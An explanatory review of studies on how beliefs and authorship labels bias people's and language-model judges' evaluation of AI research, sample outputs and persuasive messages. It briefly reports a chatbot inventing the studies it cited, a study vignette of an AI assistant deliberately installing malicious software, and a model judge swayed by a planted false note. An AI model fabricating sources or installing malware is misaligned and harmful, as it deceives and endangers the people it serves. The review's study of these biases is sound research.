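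Knowing about AI may not protect readers much either. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on spotting faulty arguments, reported a lot of experience with AI, yet labels stating who had written a text still affected their judgements. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants' belief in AI predictions of their own behaviour depended more on a positive attitude to AI, and on belief in the paranormal, than on familiarity with AI.

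Beliefs can also distort how people read a chart, even when no arithmetic is required. In the experiments in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (2022), participants estimated the strength of correlations in scatterplots. They saw each set of points once with meaningful labels, such as environmental regulation and air quality, and once with the axes marked only X and Y. With the meaningful labels, people who believed the two things were related saw a stronger correlation, and people who did not believe it saw a weaker one. Beliefs about AI could similarly lead people to misjudge trends in charts of AI research, although these experiments were not about AI.

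Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, studied a judgement closer to persuasion. They asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two passages on the same topic, one by a chatbot and one by a student. The passages were unlabelled, but about nine in ten participants could tell which was which. Those who preferred the chatbot's passage praised its evidence, although the chatbot had made up the studies it cited. Those who preferred the student's passage often mistook its fluency for logic.

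In a second survey of student volunteers, Cun and colleagues found that opinions of AI's logical ability were related to the ratings (p = 0.001), and concluded that preconceptions had shaped the ratings. The evidence for this is poor. Unless the columns are mislabelled, people who preferred the chatbot's passage had a lower opinion of AI's logic on average (3.46) than people who preferred the student's (3.76). In the first survey, participants described their views of AI writing only after rating the passages, so the passages may have influenced their views instead.

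### Professional readers

Hemesath and Tepe took their design from experiments with people who use such figures at work. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to interpret information about public and private providers of schooling and elderly care. They also tested whether having to justify an evaluation would reduce bias, and found politicians more resistant to such measures than the public.

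For scientists, the closest evidence comes from peer review. Koehler's finding that they prefer reports that agree with them had a precedent in a 1977 experiment by Mahoney, who gave reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers were significantly harsher if the results contradicted their theory. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes Mahoney's experiment and reports a new one with reviewers of AI research. Students applied to review for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, by reviewing one of 19 unpublished papers. A checklist on the first page of each paper stated whether the authors had submitted their code. For a randomly chosen half of the applicants, it added that NeurIPS, another leading conference, had rejected the paper.

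In the 133 usable reviews, reviewers who saw the notice scored the same papers 0.78 points lower overall on a ten-point scale than reviewers who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they rated quality 0.46 points lower and originality 0.21 points lower, though the difference in originality was not statistically significant. They were no less confident in their judgements than the other reviewers.

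This experiment has an advantage over Hemesath and Tepe's because Stelmakh and colleagues created the expectation themselves and assigned it at random. But the notice made reviewers expect a bad paper and had nothing to do with whether AI can match people. The participants were also novices, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying the result to senior reviewers.

Some reduction may be reasonable, since a rejection is evidence about a paper, but it is weak evidence. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

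Readers who distrust their own judgement could ask a language model to assess a study, but its assessment can also be biased. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers that named an AI as the author than to otherwise identical papers. They did not lower the scores of papers that said an AI had only assisted.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) found the opposite leaning, in favor of AI. Human experts gave research proposals by AI and by people almost the same average score (3.51 and 3.50), while Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI proposals 4.47 and the human ones 3.59. A ChatGPT model showed a similar gap, and the paper attributes both gaps to a preference for AI-style writing. Neither paper tested how models judge research that compares AI with people.

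More time with the evidence does not necessarily lead experts to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risks of AI to examine the question together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that their views converged little over months of structured discussion, and that the remaining disagreement was mostly about causes and forecasts, not moral values. Bias on either side could explain this, but so could different priors that everyone updated correctly.

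### The missing test on persuasion studies

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies what readers expect of AI and then has them judge a study of AI persuasion. Nor does anyone seem to have tested how researchers or peer reviewers judge such a study. The German experiments are the closest substitute, but their results may not carry over.

Persuasion studies usually report effects that are already calculated, so they are hard to misread in the way that people misread the parking table. A reader's attitude to AI has more influence on questions that calculation can't settle, such as whether the human persuaders had enough reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues offered their best-performing laypeople prizes of up to £1,000, plus bonuses that averaged about £8 per conversation. One reader may find this generous, while another may think that a professional campaigner would have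 tried harder. The experiments on biased assimilation are a better guide to such disagreements than the German tables because people in them judged whole studies, but none of the studies they judged was about AI.

The other reason is that it is harder to say which result fits a reader's attitude to AI. An AI that processes parking permits well is good news for people who like AI, but one that out-argues people is both impressive and alarming. Someone who finds AI sinister might readily accept that an AI out-argued people because it confirms their fears, while someone who thinks chatbots are overrated might reject the same result. Both could get the same score on the negative half of the attitude scale, but in a study of persuasion their biases would point in opposite directions and could cancel out in the average.

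## What people infer from a single example of a model's output

Many people learn about language models from single examples, such as a screenshot of a silly mistake or a conversation in which a chatbot changed someone's mind, and never see a table of results. To judge the model overall, they have to guess how it would do on other tasks. Such guesses are often right when they are about a person, because someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add. A model's strengths may not follow the same pattern.

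### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this guess a mathematical form. A person's belief that a model f will answer question x correctly is b(x | f), a probability between 0 and 1. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function. The change in belief is

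Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If someone thinks a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, and lowers this to 50% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, Δ is −0.2. The function describes what people believe, justified or not, so it need not follow Bayes' rule.

To measure what people infer from a single answer, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and then asked about the first question again. They did not name the model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers changed nobody's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs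 would change beliefs, and used those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 responses.

The topics of the questions strongly affected whether people changed their beliefs. The researchers scored each prediction method by how often it would rank a pair of questions that changed beliefs above one that did not, where guessing scores 0.5. A method given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69, and BERT, which used the full text, scored 0.81. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was very likely to change beliefs about how the model would do on metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom was unlikely to change beliefs about how it would do on arithmetic.

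Errors also had more influence than successes. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This could be reasonable, since an error is more informative to someone who expected the model to be right.

### How a stronger model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it can score lower when a user chooses what to ask it. Suppose a user correctly infers that the first model can do only arithmetic, wrongly infers that the second can do all three, and asks each model only what they think it can answer. If the user has equal numbers of each kind of question, the first model gets all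 of its questions right and the second gets two thirds right.

In general, performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions. When people choose the questions, h depends on what they believe about the model.

The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. They scored how well these beliefs matched the models' actual answers, and penalised misplaced trust more heavily for cautious users. The columns show how confident a user must be before relying on the model. Higher scores are better.

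| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for users who needed to be 50% or 90% sure and the worst for those who needed to be 99% sure. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the best and worst models differ by only 0.013 at 99%, and the scores rely on 500 sampled pairs and estimated beliefs. However, a second scoring method also ranked GPT-4 last at 99%.

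These models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. People's guesses may also have changed with experience, as Vafa and colleagues expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described performance as jagged, with systems that excel at complex tasks making basic errors, so the mismatch could still occur, but we don't know how large it is now.

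### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

In a small test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other humans' answers better than models' answers. One explanation is that they judge models by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

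Here λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for someone who assumes that AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with.

Projection affects how much a person learns from one answer. Suppose a strong maths student fails an easy problem 2% of the time and a weak student fails it 20% of the time. A failure is ten times as likely to come from the weak student. If the strong student fails a hard problem 60% of the time and the weak student 90%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the weak one. A mistake on an easy problem is therefore a worse sign than a mistake on a hard one when a person makes it, but not when it comes from an AI that fails equally often at every level of difficulty.

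In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average human, and did about equally well on problems that humans found easy and hard. The 911 people who predicted its answers expected it to get about 90% right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For every extra 10 percentage points of humans who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points. People who predicted a human's answers lowered their estimate by 6 to 7 points.

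The participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one other problem. As projection would predict, a correct answer raised their expectations more when the problem was hard than when it was easy, and a wrong answer lowered them more when the problem was easy. The estimates imply differences of about 13 percentage points for correct answers and 5 for wrong ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't regard this simply as a bias, because someone who knows little about AI has to start from some assumption. But in another of their experiments, the error persisted despite a lot of feedback. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while the human succeeded 23% of the time on one set and 78% on the other, so the best policy was to choose the AI only for the first set. When the AI had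 a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A field experiment showed about 900 current and expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. Some saw mistakes that a person could more easily have made, and others saw stranger ones. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make a human-like mistake by explaining where to install the seat, or a stranger one by recommending baby food. A separate group of parents had rated all the mistaken answers as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more human-like mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

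A newer experiment found less evidence of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a $0.50 reward. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did.

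These results may differ from the earlier ones because participants saw ten attempts and then a summary of the error rate, which gave them less reason to read much into any one mistake. Anthis and colleagues planted the errors, so the experiment can't show how well people predict a current model.

### Blaming one algorithm for another's failure

People also hold an error against systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of care had been wrongly cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. Other experiments used different benefits and states.

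| Experiment | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud, people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with algorithms described as varied | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much the failure changed anyone's mind. Participants might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. But a general distrust of algorithms would not explain why the gap nearly disappeared when participants learned that different states' algorithms had little in common. Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are, and participants did rate them that way (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). The gap was no smaller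 among those who scored higher on a test of knowledge about AI. In another experiment, it disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

Later work on immoral behaviour found a similar pattern only in some conditions. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an AI or human assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. In the first study, with 720 participants, this lowered opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants about equally. In the second, with 684, the assistant had a name and participants judged much broader groups. The AI's behaviour lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's behaviour did not lower opinions of humans in general.

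With language models, some of this transfer is justified. Many products run on the same model, so a mistake in one of them is evidence about the others. It is much weaker evidence about another company's model, or one released two years later.

People also seem to judge one ability of an AI by its others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) found something similar among people writing persuasive advertisements with a model's help. Writers who had first used it in Spanish asked it for English text 10 times, compared with 28 times for those who started in English, although the English model was the same. A reader who has seen a chatbot fail at something unrelated could therefore underestimate how well it persuades.

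### Choosing one conversation from a hundred

Reports on AI persuasion often include a few sample conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from experiments with 18,978 conversations, about one in 800. They withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work. Transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts matched with changes in attitude. The researchers published the data needed to reproduce their results, so others can check the averages, but readers who want to see what AI persuasion looks like have only the examples.

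Suppose that an AI talks to 100 people and their agreement with a policy changes as follows. The figures are invented.

| Change in rating | Number of people |
|---|---|
| −40 | 1 |
| −10 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |
| +10 | 25 |
| +30 | 28 |
| +70 | 1 |

The average change across the 100 people is +10 points. An enthusiast who publishes the best conversation shows a gain of 70 points, seven times the average, while a sceptic who publishes the worst shows a loss of 40, which makes the AI seem to drive people away, and both transcripts are genuine. Even one conversation picked at random tells a reader little about the average, because 46 of the 100 people didn't move or moved the wrong way. The average of 24 conversations drawn at random from a large study with the same spread would still have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way.

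As a study gets larger, its average becomes more reliable, but its most persuasive conversation becomes a more misleading example. If changes in opinion follow a bell curve, the largest change in 100 conversations will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest in 10,000 will be almost 4 above it.

The conversation with the largest change in rating may not show persuasion. Suppose that the ratings of 100 people in a control group change by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The largest rise among them will typically be almost 40 points. Choosing the largest change tends to select changes that happened by chance, and readers can't identify these from the transcript because it doesn't show how the person would have answered without the conversation.

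An example picked from many conversations is much weaker evidence than one drawn at random. Suppose that a strong persuader produces a spectacular success in 5% of conversations and a weak one in 2%. A spectacular success in a randomly chosen conversation is then 2.5 times as likely if the persuader is strong. But someone who searches 100 conversations has a 99% chance of finding at least one if the persuader is strong and an 87% chance if it is weak. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.15, so the example should hardly change anyone's mind. The same applies when a sceptic searches for an embarrassing failure.

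A selected transcript is better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it. If a developer says that its model never invents statistics, one conversation containing an invented statistic proves the developer wrong, even if someone searched a long time to find it. To learn how often the model invents statistics, a reader needs a count from all the conversations or from a random sample.

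## How labels and prior agreement change judgements of written arguments

Readers of a sample conversation usually know that an AI took part in it, and this may affect how convincing they find the AI's arguments. To measure this effect, researchers give all participants the same text and vary only the source label, which is what they say about who or what wrote it.

### Early studies

The first experiments suggested that an AI label makes a message seem worse. Karinshak and colleagues (2023), who found that people rated GPT-3's vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also tested labels. Lim and Schmälzle (2023) report in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* that people in Karinshak's study rated messages labelled as AI-generated lower for argument strength and effectiveness than messages with a CDC label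 or no label. The CDC's standing as a national health agency may explain part of the gap between the AI and CDC labels, so the comparison with unlabelled messages is better evidence of the AI label's effect.

Lim and Schmälzle had 142 people aged 18 to 24 rate 30 short messages against vaping. An open model called Bloom wrote half of them, and the rest were tweets by people. Without labels, the AI messages averaged 4.31 on a five-point scale and the tweets 4.18. Among participants who saw true labels, the averages were 4.23 for the AI messages and 4.21 for the tweets. The narrowing of the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the fall in the AI messages' ratings was not (p = 0.41), and the labels did not significantly change how participants ranked the messages.

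The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang on texts that correct false health claims. An "AI-written" label made these texts less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

The early evidence therefore points to a small penalty for AI. Most of it concerns rated persuasiveness, not attitude change.

### A test of attitude change

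For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write messages of about 100 words on four policy issues, such as whether colleges should pay athletes a salary, and corrected the factual errors by hand. They chose issues on which few Americans have firm views, to give the messages a good chance of persuading people. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their agreement with one of the proposals from 0 to 100, read the message in favour of it and rated their agreement again.

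The researchers told one group that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told another that it came from a policy expert with the same training, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants picked a numbered model or expert from a list of ten, although every choice led to the same text.

| Label | Rise in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
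| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

Support rose by 9.74 pp on average, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant. After adjusting for the policy and for people's starting attitudes, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the AI label reduced the rise by 1.0 pp compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 0.8). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.1 pp (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0). Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label the better guide to labelling laws, because most such laws would label AI texts and leave human ones unlabelled.

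The 9.74 pp is not strictly a persuasive effect, because there was no control group. Participants also saw their first answer when they gave their second rating, which may have led some to stay near it and others to show that they had changed their minds. Neither problem affects the comparison between labels.

Most participants believed the labels. Gallegos and colleagues put the figure at 92.0% across the two labelled groups, with 94.6% in the AI-label group and 89.3% in the human-label group. This count is generous because it includes people who had not wondered about the author until the researchers asked. In the group without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

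Readers therefore imagine an author even when a text is unlabelled. In *Says Who?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) found that the personality readers attribute to an author correlates with how convincing they find the argument and with their own stance on the issue.

The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 pp between labels, but not a much smaller one. It would detect a true difference of 1 pp only about one time in five, and would have needed around 11,000 participants to detect it 80% of the time. The result rules out a large penalty for the AI label on these issues, but the interval is wide enough that the AI label could still reduce the message's effect by more than a quarter compared with the human label.

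When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had rejected their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 percentage points (p = 0.063). This might be a better estimate of a label's effect on people who believe it. It might also result from the exclusions themselves, which removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. If people who recognise a false label are also harder to persuade, removing more of them from the human-label group would raise that group's average.

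The AI label had a stronger effect on older participants, reducing the shift by 3.1 percentage points compared with the human label (interval 0.5 to 5.8). Of the several subgroups the researchers examined, this was the only one with a clear difference, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### When an AI label makes people more receptive

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found that an AI label can even help a message. In four preregistered experiments, 2,116 participants each read a message that argued against their own position. The researchers had prepared the messages but told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a person or group had.

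| Topic | AI source | Human source | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | Another participant | Source seemed less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading |
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | Expert on the topic | The same |
| Vaccination | Bard | Social media influencer | More receptive, keener to share the message and to seek more information |
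| Gun control | PaLM 2 | Advocacy group | More receptive, keener to share, warmer towards the other side |

Participants saw even an expert as more partisan than ChatGPT, rating the expert's wish to persuade at 6.54 and ChatGPT's at 5.26. They also thought ChatGPT was better informed. In the gun control experiment, people who thought an AI had written the message gave their opponents a warmth score of 40.5, compared with 36.0 among those who thought an advocacy group had written it.

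In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), Tormala explains that people often dismiss an opponent because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and only trying to win. They don't assume this about an AI. An AI's advantage should therefore shrink when people stop seeing it as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* offers some evidence for this. It reports that, in live chats, hints of bias against a person's party made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive.

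### Why the two sets of results differ

Lu and colleagues mostly measured how open people felt to the opposing view, and describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. People can feel open to an argument, or rate it highly, without changing their opinion. But the difference in measures can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both teams asked whether participants would share the message, and only Lu and colleagues found that the AI label made them keener to do so.

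The human sources also differed. An influencer or an advocacy group has an obvious interest in pushing a view, while the policy expert in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues was probably about as trustworthy as an unnamed human source can be. Lu and colleagues report no group that read the message without a label, so we can't tell from their results whether the AI label made people more open or the human label made them less so. Their experiment with an expert comes closest to a fair comparison, but for that experiment they report only what participants thought of the source, not how receptive they were.

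Agreement with the message may matter just as much. Everyone in the experiments by Lu and colleagues read an attack on their own side of a dispute. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, participants read the same message whatever their starting attitude, on issues without well-known opposing sides. If an AI label works by making an argument seem less like an attack from an opponent, it would probably have little effect on such issues. It might still have helped among people who initially opposed the policy, but Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the labels' effect differed by five characteristics, and starting attitude was not one of them.

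The wording of the label could also have hidden a penalty for AI authorship. Gallegos and colleagues called both the AI and the human source experts, and they acknowledge that people may have reacted to the claim of expertise as well as to whether the author was an AI or a human. A plain "AI-generated" label might have done worse, as it did in some of the early studies.

A lack of participants can't explain why only the vaccination experiment found an advantage for AI, since it had about 265 people per group, half as many as the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The larger experiment is also hard to reconcile with a substantial advantage, because its interval puts the AI label at most 0.8 percentage points ahead of the human one. Its result fits better with the small penalty in the early studies, though it had too few participants to confirm or exclude a penalty of that size.

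The choice of human source and the reader's disagreement with the message seem the most likely explanations. The two sets of experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which matters more.

### Literary style with true and false labels

A label has a stronger effect when readers judge style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retold a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from an English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people then chose the passage that better matched the style in each of five pairs. Thirteen language models did the same task.

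Some participants saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels that credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. The table shows how often each group chose the passage GPT-4 really wrote.

| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 pp |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 pp |

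People slightly preferred the AI's passages when they were unlabelled, but this preference disappeared when the passages had true labels. Haverals and Martin's measure of bias, 13.7 percentage points, combines the AI text's loss from a true label with its gain from a false one. The 7.5-point difference between true labels and no labels better measures how much honest labelling reduces preference for an AI text, though it also includes any benefit the rival passage gained from its own label.

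The labels named GPT-4 and Queneau, a celebrated author, so people may have been responding to Queneau's fame as well as to his being human. Haverals and Martin checked this by repeating the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label that credited "an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large as before. But they ran these checks only on models, so the results don't show whether fame affected people's judgements.

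All 13 models showed a stronger bias than the human participants. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by Queneau and by one another. The difference between swapped and true labels was 25.8 percentage points, so the bias did not depend on GPT-4's writing.

The models also gave reasons for their choices, and these reasons changed with the label. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this failed attempt in 11 of 38 cases when its label was true, and in 23 of 36 when the label said that a human had written it. One model praised the passage for leaving out the letter. The false label did not have this benefit among people, of whom 12 of 31 chose the passage with a true label and 6 of 33 with a false one. The groups are small, but people seem to have been more likely than the models to check whether the passage followed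 the rule.

Two differences probably explain why people reacted to labels here but not in the policy experiment. Many people think machines are good with facts and poor at art, so an AI label creates different expectations for a policy argument than for a passage in Cockney dialect. People here also had to choose between two labelled texts shown side by side, so even a slight preference could decide the choice when the texts were almost equally good. Each reader of the policy messages saw only one label and gave a score.

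### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters, because it is fast and cheap. The result for literary style suggests that a label may affect such a judge's scores more than a person's.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with opinions on 24 disputed topics. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. The same models then scored their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 assessments. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

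When the statements had no source, the models agreed strongly with almost all of them, and average scores were above 90%. Attributing the statements to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek and 0.34 for Grok. These three also lowered their scores slightly when the statements were attributed to a person, while o3-mini raised its scores for both kinds of author. The difference between human and AI labels was therefore well under one point.

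A difference this small can be consistent with the swing of 34 pp in the literary test. As an invented example, suppose that a judge scores passages from 0 to 100, that the gap between two rival passages varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that an AI label lowers a passage's score by 1 point. The judge will then prefer the AI's passage in 31% of pairs with true labels and 69% with swapped labels, a swing of 38 pp. A bias measured in choices therefore can't be compared directly with a bias measured in scores.

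Nationality made a much larger difference in the tests by Germani and Spitale. When the prompt attributed statements to a person from China, Deepseek's agreement fell by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok scored a statement in favour of public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA".

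Germani and Spitale interpret these cases as a shortcut in which the model judges whether a statement fits its supposed author. If they are right, a persuasion researcher who includes details about the author in a prompt could easily get scores for how typical the argument is of that author instead of how good it is.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that model judges comparing pairs of answers preferred those labelled as written by an expert, followed by those labelled as from another human, a language model and, last, an "unknown" source. On one set of texts, the preference for a human over a model reached 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for a Gemini model. Judges may treat the word "unknown" as a bad sign, so researchers who want to hide the source can avoid this by leaving the label out.

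Letting the judge check the facts does not always help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect the result of a database task. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived intact, but a false note from an earlier "expert" check lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70, and the judge failed the work. This is a single example, and software is easier to check than an argument.

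### Agreement mistaken for persuasiveness

A model judge can be biased even when the prompt does not mention an author, because the claim itself may agree or disagree with what the model learned in training. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two new datasets. ConvinceQA contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which include matters of opinion, misinformation, and harmful stereotypes or advice. RevealQA contains 2,947 minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the group they describe.

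In the researchers' simplest test, a model judge rated the persuasiveness of a sentence that contained no argument. It gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7. When they changed "can" to "cannot", the rating rose to 6, and the model mentioned evidence that the sentence did not contain. Human raters gave both sentences 1, because neither offers any reason to believe it.

All 15 models in the study showed this bias. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from about 0.8 points for a small Qwen model to 2.6 for Aya Expanse. For misinformation, it reached 3.4. Some models also scored well-made arguments for a claim they rejected lower than a bare statement of the opposite.

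The rating of 6 is too high, whether it measures how well someone argued or how many minds the sentence would change. A bare statement offers no argument, and almost everyone already believes that bleach does not cure COVID-19. One could argue that the models are using a reasonable prior when they favour true claims, because true claims are easier to defend. That reasoning works better for longer arguments, where a false conclusion might make real readers suspicious too.

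Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, to separate bias from a preference for truth, since there are no facts about him. They trained one copy of a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him. Both copies then rated claims about him.

| Sentence or argument | Training documents | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
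| "Soriel Anvik is smart" | Praise | 1 | 6 |
| Strong argument against him | Praise | 7 | 1 |
| "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" | Criticism | 1 | 7 |
| "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" | Criticism | 7 | 1 |

The researchers changed only the training documents, so the new beliefs must have caused the changes in the ratings. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between what models believe and what they rate highly. But the table shows some of the largest changes. Zahraei and colleagues report average changes of between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The training was also extreme, since one copy went through its documents 40 times and the other 500 times. The test shows that beliefs can bias a judge, but not how much of the bias in ordinary models comes from beliefs.

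Tulu 3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of ordinary training. Its gap on misinformation was 2.4 points after it learned from example answers, and 3.3 points after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last stage of training hardly changed the gap.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts to reduce the bias, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the claim. None removed the bias for misinformation or harmful claims, and explicit instructions of this kind made it worse in 35% to 43% of the conditions. In 88% of the explanations for high ratings of bare statements, the judge noted the lack of evidence but gave a high score anyway, often because the claim was generally accepted.

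The same bias appeared with other kinds of text. When two debate speeches had the same structure, GPT-4o mini scored the one on the true side about 2 points higher on harmful topics. OLMo-3 scored the true side only 0.4 points higher at first, but 2.9 points higher when prompted to explain its reasoning. Most of the models in the study are small or now out of date, so the size of the bias in the latest judge models is unknown.

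### What a model's persuasion score measures

A persuasion score from a model judge reflects both the quality of an argument and the judge's agreement with its conclusion. If an AI and a human both argue for the same carbon tax, the judge's view of the tax should raise or lower both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. But if the judge gives every argument for a false claim a 1, subtraction doesn't help, because a clumsy argument and a dangerously persuasive one get the same score.

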